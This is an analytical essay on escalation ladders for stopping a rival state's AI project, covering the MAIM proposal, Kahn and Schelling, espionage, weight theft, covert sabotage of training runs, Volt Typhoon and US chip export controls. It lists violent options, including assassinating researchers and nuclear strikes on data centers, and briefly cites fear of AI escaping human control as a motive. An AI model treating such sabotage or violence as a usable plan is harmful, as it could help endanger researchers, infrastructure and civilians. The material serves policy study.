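# Escalation Ladders for Stopping a Rival's AI Project, from Espionage to Physical Strikes

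## What an escalation ladder is and how it has been applied to AI projects

An escalation ladder is a list of actions open to a state in a conflict, ordered from least to most severe. Each class of action is a rung, and a threshold is a line between rungs that both sides can recognize. American strategists developed the idea during the Cold War to think about how a crisis between nuclear powers might grow into a nuclear war, and where it might stop before then.

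In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state would act to stop a rival from building an AI system powerful enough to dominate it. The state would spy on the project, then sabotage it in secret, then attack it openly, and as a last resort bomb the data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". They argue that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers and that it is worth maintaining as a policy.

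### Kahn's 44 rungs

Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965, reissued in 2010) set out a ladder of 44 rungs, with a decision to make at each one before escalating further. A review in The Harvard Crimson (1965) described the lowest rung as an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the highest as a "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. Six thresholds lie between them. Kahn began as a physicist and in 1947 joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US Air Force. In 1960 he still wrote that escalation would probably run out of control. An essay in Prospect traces his later, more orderly picture to the superpowers' survival of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

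Many of the lower rungs involve ordinary hostility, such as diplomatic gestures and shows of force. Rung 8 covers harassing acts of violence, which a state may carry out secretly or without attribution. Nuclear weapons are first used at rung 15, either by accident or in a way made to look accidental. The first unmistakably deliberate use comes at rung 21.

In the text reproduced in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, one of Kahn's thresholds bears directly on AI. It separates attacks that spare the enemy's homeland from attacks that hit it, and Kahn thought that crossing it would open the way to large-scale violence. Rung 28, above that threshold, covers attacks on expensive installations such as dams and uranium enrichment plants. Kahn had nuclear strikes in mind, so a conventional missile strike on a data center has no exact place on his ladder, though it would still hit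 the enemy's homeland.

Kahn called his ladder a "scenario generator" and warned against treating it as a template for every crisis. He also compared escalation to an elevator in a seven-floor department store, where each floor offers several options that vary in intensity but still suit that floor. States could go down as well as up. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, told Prospect that the ladder is "too neat" and can be dangerously misleading without Kahn's explanations. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) objected that this whole literature relied on rational choice, when people might not choose rationally once somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

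Kahn also drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder, which differed from the American one. The best-known AI ladder comes from three authors in the United States, and officials in Beijing might likewise put the rungs in a different order or draw the lines elsewhere.

### Why recognizable thresholds can limit a war

RAND's 2008 monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. More violence is therefore not always escalation. Daniel Post, who teaches at the US Naval War College, told Prospect that extra Russian air sorties in Ukraine would not count, but a Russian attack on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would. *Dangerous Thresholds* also describes how the American campaign against Japanese merchant shipping in the Second World War grew from almost nothing until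 it had wrecked Japan's economy, without any single step changing the terms of the war.

*The Strategy of Conflict*, which the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1960, gives the classic explanation of why an enemy might respect a line that nobody has agreed on. Schelling (1980) considers two sides that would both rather stop somewhere than fight without limit, but cannot simply negotiate a stopping place. Each has to guess where the other expects it to stop, and a conspicuous position makes that easier because it stands out from positions that differ only by degree. The argument for stopping there may be no better than "If not here, where?", but that can be enough. Troops who fall back to a river can make a stand there without seeming ready to fall back further, but if they give up the river, no later spot is as convincing. Similarly, a bargainer who has demanded 60 percent can retreat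 to 50 and hold firm, but if he goes to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding.

Schelling's best evidence was that Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, and that the Korean War stayed limited. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a passage that lists the restraints in Korea: the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China or use nuclear weapons, and its enemy did not attack American bases in Japan. Schelling explains how limits can arise without negotiation, but he does not estimate how often they will.

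He also compared a crisis to two rivals roped together on a curved slope that steepens toward a chasm, where neither knows which step will make them slip. This image is more apt than the ladder when leaders don't know where they stand, because the ladder describes deliberate choices by leaders who do.

### Kinds of escalation and kinds of deterrence

*Vertical* escalation is movement up the ladder, toward more intense violence. HCSS, a strategic studies center in The Hague, distinguishes this from *horizontal* escalation, which moves into another place, time or domain. A state would escalate horizontally if it lost a data center to a cyberattack and responded by disabling a satellite. Kahn included a version of this at rung 13, where one side retaliates in a different theater from the main conflict, which keeps each act fairly low on the ladder while the overall crisis deepens.

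*Dangerous Thresholds* sorts escalation by how it comes about. A state may escalate deliberately, either to gain an advantage or to send a signal. Accidental escalation comes from mistakes, such as bombing the wrong target. In *inadvertent* escalation, a state does what it intended, but the enemy sees the act as far more serious than the state expected. This last kind matters most for AI, because governments have long experience of how rivals react to troop movements but hardly any of how they would react to a sabotaged AI model. The monograph recommends clarifying thresholds on all sides, as does the MAIM paper, although others dispute that declaring a ladder makes war less likely.

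The last distinction is between two kinds of deterrence, the effort to dissuade an opponent from an action by making that action less attractive. *Deterrence by denial* persuades the opponent that the action will fail, as with a threat to wreck an AI project before it is finished. *Deterrence by punishment* persuades it that even success would leave it worse off because of harm inflicted elsewhere, as with a threat to attack its ports or cities unless it abandons the project. *Dangerous Thresholds* judges denial more reliable, since an enemy with a lot at stake will endure a great deal of punishment. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, applied this distinction to MAIM in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, and concludes that a state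 relying on MAIM would be driven toward punishment, the more dangerous of the two.

### What there is to attack, and why a rival might want to

A modern AI model consists of weights, the numbers it learns in training. A developer produces them in a training run, a computation that often lasts weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. The chips sit in data centers, which need cooling and a great deal of electricity. A thief who copies the finished weights can run the model without paying for the training, though he still needs chips.

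An attacker can therefore target the weights, the training run, the chips, the building or the power supply. The physical targets are also scarce. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that most of the computing power is in large data centers. They add that leading AI companies spend far more on computing power than on researchers or data.

They expect attacks because rivals would fear two things, *dominance* and *loss of control*. Dominance has a lesser form, in which AI gives a state weapons that let it subdue its enemies without affecting the nuclear balance, and a greater form, a "strategic monopoly", in which the state can also neutralize their nuclear forces. Loss of control means that an AI system escapes human direction and endangers everybody, including the rival. A destabilizing AI project is one that rivals believe could lead to either.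 Safety assurances would therefore not remove a rival's fears, because a project under perfect control could still produce a monopoly.

Both fears apply to what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors fully autonomously rather than merely assisting human researchers. For example, an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times, would in theory do the work of a million researchers. The argument holds with a much smaller gain, since even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Hendrycks has proposed the recursion as a red line. He thinks it would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it in that time. Abecassis replies that others consider a faster recursion plausible, and that a rival who waited for it to begin would be reacting at the last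 possible moment.

There are also reasons to doubt the fear of dominance, which Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy reviews in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means a system better than people in every strategically important domain. Delaney observes that the outcome depends on the size of the gap between rivals, so a state that always stays close behind is unlikely to lose its independence just because its rival reached ASI a week earlier. He also notes that even a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon, which would leave the weaker side with dozens of warheads to fire back. But a rival decides whether to attack based on its own forecast. If its leaders believe they face permanent subjection, a good argument that they are mistaken will prevent a strike on the data center only if they hear it and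 accept it.

### From the first proposals to the MAIM ladder

The idea of coercing a rival's AI project is older than MAIM. In 2022 Haydn Belfield considered what a state should do when it has convincing evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. He called this the "rival AI deployment problem" and saw three possible responses: acquiesce, negotiate an agreement beforehand, or threaten coercion. His coercive options formed a short ladder, from sanctions through clandestine operations to military strikes, and his running example was the campaign against Iran's nuclear program. He thought an agreement was the least bad choice because coercion could escalate unintentionally.

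In a 2023 *TIME* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, brought the top rung of that ladder to a mass audience. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said that its signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Such a strike would enforce an agreement among many states, whereas MAIM requires only that rivals can each disable the other's project and know it, with no agreement between them.

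*Superintelligence Strategy* gives its own example of a ladder, with five rungs and a named line below each of the upper four.

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence services read the developers' workplace messages, get into employees' devices and watch the facilities. They learn what the project is doing and what an attack would have to hit.
2. **Covert sabotage**, above the *covert sabotage threshold*. The attacker degrades training runs so that the finished model disappoints, or makes chips fail more often than they should. The authors' precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. They also put the theft of weights on this rung.
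3. **Overt cyberattack**, above the *overt sabotage threshold*. The attacker deletes code, or disrupts data centers and the power plants that supply them, and the victim can see that somebody has done it.
4. **Kinetic strike**, above the *kinetic threshold*. The targets are the same data centers and power plants, and the means is physical force. The authors think that this step is probably unnecessary.
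5. **Broader hostilities**, above a line that the authors label simply *escalation to broader hostilities*. The attacker hits many data centers at once or threatens things unconnected with AI. Here the AI ladder joins the older ones, and the authors say so: a state at this point may start "climbing up existing escalation ladders".

Weight theft has an odd place on the ladder. A thief who copies the weights narrows the gap between the two sides but leaves the victim's project intact, so the act looks more like espionage than sabotage. Delaney even counts it as a reason for restraint, since a state that can keep stealing the leader's models may never fall far enough behind to need an attack.

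Some thresholds are also clearer than others. The kinetic threshold resembles Schelling's river, because nobody can mistake a missile strike for a software fault. The line between covert and overt sabotage is much less clear, because it depends on what the victim knows. An attacker may believe it is still on the second rung when the victim's engineers have already traced the damage and its government regards the attack as open. The attacker has then escalated inadvertently, a risk that the ladder's design creates.

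### Delaney's harsher list

Delaney's list is more severe. He assumes that China is the attacker and the United States leads in AI, but notes that the logic would hold for other pairs. He counts an attack campaign as effective if it delays American development by at least six months. His ladder has six steps, in ascending order: cyberattacks on training runs and data centers, unattributed physical sabotage, frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the continental United States. He considers each step much less likely than the one before.

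Two of his choices are missing from the MAIM ladder. Unattributed physical sabotage is both kinetic and covert, so it fits neither the second rung nor the fourth. Assassination targets people, the one input to AI research that *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves off its ladder. The nuclear options come closest to guaranteeing a long delay (Delaney estimates that an electromagnetic pulse would set a project back by years), but they are also the steps for which an attacker could least expect to escape punishment.

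Neither list has a rung for economic pressure, so the following table adds one. Belfield started with economic pressure, and Delaney mentions sanctions and export controls as pressure that states may also apply. The table's entries on wider war are inferences from the nature of each act, not records of events.

| Rung | Target | What the victim sees | Can it be reversed? | Main route to wider war |
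|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Messages, devices and facilities of developers | Usually nothing | The project loses nothing, but its secrets stay out | The victim finds the intrusion and takes it for preparation of an attack |
| Economic pressure | Supply of chips, finance, trade | The whole measure, often with an announcement | Yes, the sender can lift it | Counter-sanctions, or a failure that sends the sender up the ladder |
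| Covert sabotage | Training runs, chips, weights | Poor results or faults that look accidental | Mostly: developers can go back to an earlier version. Stolen weights cannot be recalled | Discovery, then retaliation against the suspected author |
| Overt cyberattack | Data centers, power plants, code | A plain attack, perhaps with its author in doubt | Partly: copies restore data, but damaged equipment needs replacing | Damage to civilian services, then a reply in kind or by force |
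| Assassination (Delaney) | Leading researchers | The deaths of known people | No | Public demand for revenge |
| Kinetic strike | Data centers, power plants | Destruction and possibly deaths on its own soil | Only by rebuilding | A military reply to an attack on the homeland |
| Broader hostilities | Many data centers, targets unrelated to AI | War or an explicit threat of it | No | The existing conventional and nuclear ladders |
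| Nuclear use (Delaney) | AI sites, or electronics across a continent | An unmistakable nuclear attack | No | Nuclear retaliation |

### What climbing in steps is good for

Abecassis gives two reasons why a state that has decided to stop a rival's project might escalate in steps rather than begin with its most effective attack. Gradual escalation gives the target a chance to back down before the damage becomes severe. It also lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough, since nobody is sure how well they work. Delaney argues that even if the two sides never agreed on red lines, the target can infer the attacker's red lines from the attacks, and that starting with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage leaves time to negotiate. Both writers add that a state that has already taken several steps can more easily convince its rival that it means to take the next.

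The two uses conflict on the lower rungs. A target can back down only if it knows it is under attack, and covert sabotage works by hiding the attack. A hidden attack can therefore test whether mild measures suffice, but it sends no message until the victim discovers it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which provides cover for an attack. But that unpredictability also makes the test harder to interpret, because the attacker, watching from abroad, may not be able to tell whether its sabotage caused a rival's disappointing model.

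Trying a rung and waiting to see whether it has worked also takes time, so an attacker who tries them one at a time can use fewer of them the faster the project moves. If a recursion takes months, there may not be enough time to try all five this way.

### Where the AI ladder departs from Kahn's

Kahn's crises begin with a dispute in which each side wants the other to give way. The AI ladder is instead preventive, since its user attacks to stop something the rival has not yet achieved. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both the Soviet Union and China built nuclear weapons. These precedents show that governments consider prevention under such pressure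 but may decide to accept the rival's success.

Prevention changes the incentives on each rung. In Kahn's scheme, a state can hold its position for a while and wait for the other side to reconsider, but on the AI ladder the rival's project gets closer to completion during the wait. According to a 2022 article on Kahn in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, continued escalation is particularly likely when one side faces a threat to its existence or is at a disadvantage at the current level of the conflict. A state that has fallen behind in AI and believes its rival's project threatens its existence would meet both conditions. On the other hand, a preventive attack may not require any concession, because successful sabotage stops the project whether or not the victim understands why.

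The second departure is ownership. Governments own missile silos and bomber bases, but companies own most of the data centers, chips and weights on the AI ladder. In the United States, Delaney notes, many independent firms make the key decisions about AI development. A company's engineers would probably be the first to notice a covert attack, but they are used to faults in training runs and may never report this one to their government. The data centers also serve ordinary customers, so an attack aimed at one project can take down unrelated services. A president who wanted to back down would have to halt private firms with investors and competitors of their own, as well as restrain his own forces. Delaney expects the American government to take a more active role once the attacks begin, so it would gain authority over the firms only after escalation had started.

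## Intelligence collection as the first rung

Espionage is the least damaging rung, but the higher rungs depend on it. A state needs intelligence to decide whether a rival's project is dangerous enough to attack, to find the parts whose loss would set it back most, and to learn afterwards whether the attack worked.

### What an attacker needs to know

Outsiders would struggle to recognize the start of an intelligence recursion, the red line that Hendrycks proposes. Abecassis points out that the help AI gives researchers grows smoothly, so a project may never visibly cross the line. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their own next model will be at a given task, and a model can keep improving after its main training ends. A foreign intelligence service has to judge all this from a distance, relying partly on what the developers seem to believe.

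Intelligence collection can lead to two kinds of error, which Jason Ross Arnold (2025) illustrates in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* with American analysts watching China. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, and set off a needless attack. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late. The second error has a mild precedent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

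A state with poor intelligence may risk a mistaken attack if its leaders believe that missing a warning would mean permanent subjection. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility could push states into early or miscalculated escalation, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. The MAIM paper proposes that states use the threat of attack to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on spies alone. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that the state cannot monitor until it gets the inspections.

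Intelligence also determines which attacks are possible. Destructive code usually has to be written for one particular network, whereas a missile can hit any building within range. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, which was developed after extensive spying on Iranian targets and was of almost no use against anybody else. It could not have attacked North Korean centrifuges, for instance. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 also spent a long time learning how the grid worked. Iran's attacks on American banks in 2012 needed no such preparation, but they did little harm. A state that wants the option of a precise cyberattack must therefore start spying on the target well before the crisis. Otherwise, it may have to choose between measures too weak to stop the project and a missile strike.

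After an attack, the same spies can report whether the project has stalled. But sabotage puts their access at risk, since engineers who discover the damage will look for the intruder. The attacker may then lose its source of information about the project just as it has to decide whether to escalate further. If it assumes the sabotage failed, it may escalate against a project it has already stopped.

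### Why states put up with spying

Governments complain about espionage and prosecute spies, but they rarely treat it as a reason for war. Defense Priorities' *Understanding and countering cyber threats* describes most hostile activity in cyberspace as an "unending intelligence contest" that takes place below the level of armed conflict and often replaces it. Writing about AI, Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that intelligence agencies hardly need an excuse to watch a rival's technology, because that is their job even when the stakes are low.

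A case from August 2026 shows how much espionage a government will tolerate. According to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, American officials revealed that QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into the Departments of Energy and Justice, the Federal Reserve and NASA, among others, in an operation dating to 2018. The FBI had been investigating since at least 2019. The government seized three internet domains, unsealed an affidavit and published a technical warning. An assistant attorney general called these steps "going on the offensive".

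Spying can also help both sides. Arnold writes that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some spying, which supported nuclear deterrence because each could see roughly what the other had. But botched missions sometimes came close to causing a dangerous escalation. He leaves open whether the United States and China would accept a similar arrangement over AI.

### Whether the tolerance covers stolen weights

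Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of model weights at the same level as covert sabotage. Stolen weights give the thief information and also help it catch up. In practice, though, as Arnold notes, spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to build the technology first.

The evidence that states already steal model weights comes mostly from anonymous insiders. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) report that employees of leading American AI companies told them foreign states were regularly stealing weights. One researcher described a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. If the insiders are right, the thefts have not led to war, but this is weak evidence that the American government tolerates them, because it may not have known about them. Harris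 and Harris write that Washington lacks a clear picture of what the companies are building, and one former researcher told them that companies were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to officials. The models stolen so far also threatened nobody's survival. A government might react very differently to the theft of a system it expected to decide the balance of power.

One case is firmer because it involves an identified insider. Harris and Harris cite a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms. The US Justice Department treated the theft as a crime, much as it would any other industrial espionage. He took trade secrets, however, so the case does not show how Washington would respond if a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights.

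Delaney's argument that theft can make an attack unnecessary may not hold. Several national security professionals described a worse sequence to Harris and Harris, in which China watches an American company approach superintelligence, steals what it needs to reproduce the work, covertly sabotages the company, and hands the stolen technology to its own firms to finish. Delaney himself mentions that with fewer chips, China could fall behind even if it had the same models. It would then still have a motive to slow the Americans down after stealing the weights.

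### A foothold that serves two purposes

International relations scholars call it a *security dilemma* when the steps a state takes to protect itself threaten others, who respond in ways that leave everybody less safe. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) applies the idea to hacking. A state that wants to be able to damage a rival's network has to break in early, even if it only wants a deterrent or a contingency plan. If the rival finds the intruder, it cannot tell whether an attack is coming. Its judgment will depend on how much it trusts the other state, how important the network is, and how dangerous it considers intrusions in general.

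Some intrusions are even defensive. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency (NSA) got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned whom they planned to target next. Buchanan accepts that such operations can be truly defensive, but the victim still has reason to worry, because the hackers who wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does. An intruder can also cause damage by accident. In an interview with Defense One (2017), Buchanan recalled Snowden's account of how an attempt at espionage went wrong and caused an internet outage in Syria in 2012.

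Buchanan and Cunningham later examined what might happen if China or the United States found such an intruder during a crisis, a likely time to find one because both would be searching their networks harder. The threat might alarm the victim into using force, or help persuade leaders who already had other reasons to fight. Leaders might also dismiss the threat as bluster, or take it seriously and still hold back. Observational studies, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. Buchanan and Cunningham nevertheless conclude that the danger "cannot be dismissed", because those studies include no recent military crisis between great powers. They add that American policy recognized the risk of mistaking espionage for preparation for an attack, but they found no evidence that China had carefully assessed it.

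The lowest threshold on the AI ladder, between espionage and sabotage, is ambiguous. An intruder who can monitor a training run may also be able to sabotage it, and can switch from one to the other without any visible sign. The MAIM paper adds to the suspicion by recommending that states prepare cyberattacks on AI projects in advance, so a developer who found a foreign intruder would have good reason to think it was there both to spy and to prepare an attack.

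### Volt Typhoon

American officials have faced this problem with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that has broken into US infrastructure. The United States, several allies and Microsoft exposed it in May 2023. According to TRT World's *US, allies, Microsoft allege attacks by China-backed cyber actor*, Microsoft said at the time that the group had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted Guam, an important American military outpost. Microsoft had only "moderate confidence" that the hackers were working toward disrupting communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

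By February 2024 the American agencies were more certain. In an advisory published with partners including the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed intrusions into communications, energy, transport and water organizations. The American agencies wrote that the choice of targets was "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage" and concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems. This makes sense, because a water company has few secrets worth years of spying. Slovenske novice's *FBI* reports that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. It also reports that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress that China planned to hit civilian infrastructure to cause panic and weaken Americans' will to resist. Beijing denied the accusations and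 said that the United States carried out cyberattacks of its own.

US officials believed that a rival was preparing to attack the American homeland, but they did not respond with force. *What is Volt Typhoon?*, in The Conversation, describes how the FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of routers. This matches Buchanan and Cunningham's last possibility, in which leaders take the threat seriously but hold back. But this discovery came in peacetime, and during a confrontation over Taiwan, officials would have less time to investigate and more reason to expect an attack.

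Officials and researchers have since disagreed about how well the countermeasures worked. HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was 'Not Successful' at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says* reports the agency's optimistic view. But the security firm Dragos found that the group kept attacking American utilities through 2025, and The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* adds that investigators may never find some of the breaches.

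On October 28, 2026, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen revealed a second hidden network used by the hacking group Volt Typhoon and named it Silent Train. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) reports that the hackers began building it before the FBI's operation in December 2023 and used it more heavily afterwards. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims and warns that its findings are not a complete count, according to a summary of press coverage in The Vanguard USA, *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026).

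The new list of victims makes it harder to tell whether the group is spying or preparing to disrupt networks. Most of the targets were government bodies, defense contractors and universities with defense ties, which would interest any spy. But Lumen believes the concentration of targets in Hawaii, California and Texas points to planned disruption of networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) cites officials who say the targets suit both purposes.

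An AI company would have even less evidence of an intruder's intent. Investigators could infer hostile intent at a water company because there was so little to steal, but an AI developer has both valuable secrets and a training run to sabotage.

### The security paradox

Better security against spies and hackers could make the higher rungs of the ladder more tempting to a rival by making the lower ones less useful. A rival that can no longer see into a project may assume the worst about it. If it can no longer reach the project by hacking, it may turn to missiles.

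Hendrycks and colleagues oppose trying to make AI companies secure against the most capable states. They want protection against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, and argue that stronger security could take years of extreme effort. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would drive talent abroad. The company would also have to move its remaining staff to an isolated site. They think these measures would fail to keep a superpower out and would still raise the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that if a state hardens its project while refusing transparency and negotiation, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war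 once it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development.

Delaney's advice depends on which outcome one prefers. Those who want MAIM to restrain both sides should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5", the highest level of protection. With weaker security, rivals could see more and rely on cyberattacks, which would make kinetic strikes less likely. Those who would rather the United States race ahead should harden its data centers in advance, spread training across several sites, commit the country to severe retaliation for any attack, and reassure China that the United States does not intend to crush it.

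Harris and Harris make the opposing case. They believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company and that other powers probably have too, so the United States has no lead to lose until it secures those companies. On this view, weak security gives the results of American research to any state with a competent intelligence service, rather than producing a stable balance in which two superpowers watch each other. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that their proposed defenses keep out terrorists, who worry them more than a rival superpower does. But American security cannot protect a copy of the weights that another government has already stolen, and terrorists might get the weights from that government.

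The paradox also affects the two countries differently. Arnold thinks that Chinese AI companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because they have close ties to the state and China places fewer limits on domestic counterintelligence. They publish many of their models, which gives outsiders some visibility, but if they stopped, Washington would have less information than Beijing does. The United States might then be more likely than China to attack because of a false alarm.

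Harris and Harris warn that essential secure infrastructure takes years to build and that companies cannot add security at the end. A government that started before anybody thought superintelligence was close could present the work as ordinary protection of trade secrets. If it waited until its project was frightening its rivals, they would see that they were losing access to intelligence while the data centers were still vulnerable, and would have a strong reason to attack before the work was finished.

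## Sanctions, export controls and threats short of sabotage

Before damaging anything, a government alarmed by its spies' reports can press the rival to stop. It can make demands, ask for inspections, withhold chips or money, or threaten something the rival values more than the project. Because the rival can see most of this pressure and the government can withdraw it, these steps may look safer than they are. The standard example is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, which was followed by the attack on Pearl Harbor.

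### Slowing a project or changing its owner's mind

*Denial* slows a project by depriving it of something it needs, whatever its owner decides. *Compellence*, Schelling's word for making an opponent act, aims to change the owner's decision. The coercing state imposes or threatens a penalty, states a demand and promises to withdraw the penalty once the owner complies. Unlike denial, compellence requires a demand, because the owner has to know what would end the pressure.

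The sanctions on Iran were a form of compellence. The Obama administration and its allies restricted Iran's trade and finance to press it to limit its nuclear program, then eased the sanctions under a 2015 agreement. In 2018 the Trump administration left the agreement and reimposed the sanctions. A state that remembered this would want firm guarantees before it gave up an AI project in exchange for sanctions relief.

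Chip export controls cannot easily both deny China the chips it needs for an AI project and pressure it to stop that project. If Washington promised to lift the controls once China stopped, and China did stop, Chinese developers would receive the chips they needed to start again. If Washington never intends to lift them, the controls give Beijing no reason to stop.

| Measure | Cost to the target | Demand attached | What would lift it |
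|---|---|---|---|
| Public or private demand | Embarrassment, and the threat behind the demand | Pause or limit the project | A promise that the sender believes |
| Inspection request | Exposure of commercial and military secrets | Open the data centers | Admitting the inspectors |
| Controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Fewer or weaker chips, so slower training | Usually none | The sender's own change of policy |
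| Cloud-access ban | Loss of rented computing power | Usually none for the developer | A license, or a change of policy |
| Investment ban | Less foreign money and expertise | Usually none | A change of policy |
| Financial sanctions | Lost trade, banking and reserves | Whatever the sender specifies | Compliance, if the sender keeps its word |
| Threat to assets unrelated to AI | The prospect of losing them | Stop the project | Compliance |

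Public demands put both governments' reputations at stake, so making a demand privately lets a rival comply without humiliation. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy combined a public demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba with a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

A state may refuse inspection even if its project is harmless. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that military and civilian AI are so intertwined that inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was creating a destabilizing model. They call this speculative, and both sides would still have to trust the inspecting system.

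Hendrycks and colleagues put threats against unrelated assets on the top rung of their ladder, though they also suggest making them early, while a rival is still building an underground data center. Such a threat is easy to make at that stage, but if the rival keeps digging, the sender must either back down or skip the intermediate rungs and carry out the threat.

### American chip controls as denial

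The Commerce Department imposed its first broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on October 7, 2022. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, expanded them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since January 2025, the Treasury has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies.

The official wording of the chip controls shows that they are mostly denial. The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Its stated purpose is to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, and includes no demand that China halt a project or admit inspectors.

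The delay from denying a developer chips depends on how it responds to the shortage. A training run that needs 100,000 chips for three months would take about six months on half as many, if nothing else changed. But Chinese companies found other chips to use. They could not lawfully buy the best ones, but they could apparently rent time on them in foreign data centers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had itself advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing power as a service.

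The November rule closes much of that route. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. A frontier training run uses many thousands, so the rule should cover large projects but not small customers. Belfield proposed a similar measure in 2022, called "digital sanctions", in which Washington would order American cloud companies to refuse service to particular firms. The new rule also covers foreign companies' data centers.

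To deny chips to China, Washington has to compel third parties to cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their standing in the export control system. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". These threats have a demand and a deadline, but they target governments and businesses outside China.

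Washington has not tried to cut China off from advanced chips completely. In January 2026 it stopped refusing licenses by default for the H200 and similar chips and began judging each application on its merits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. An American laboratory must test samples of the chips, the exporter must show that American customers will not face delays, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The bureau said the change was needed to maintain American leadership in AI, and that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding that of the United States. It did not say it was easing the rules in exchange for a Chinese concession.

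### China's minerals and the truces

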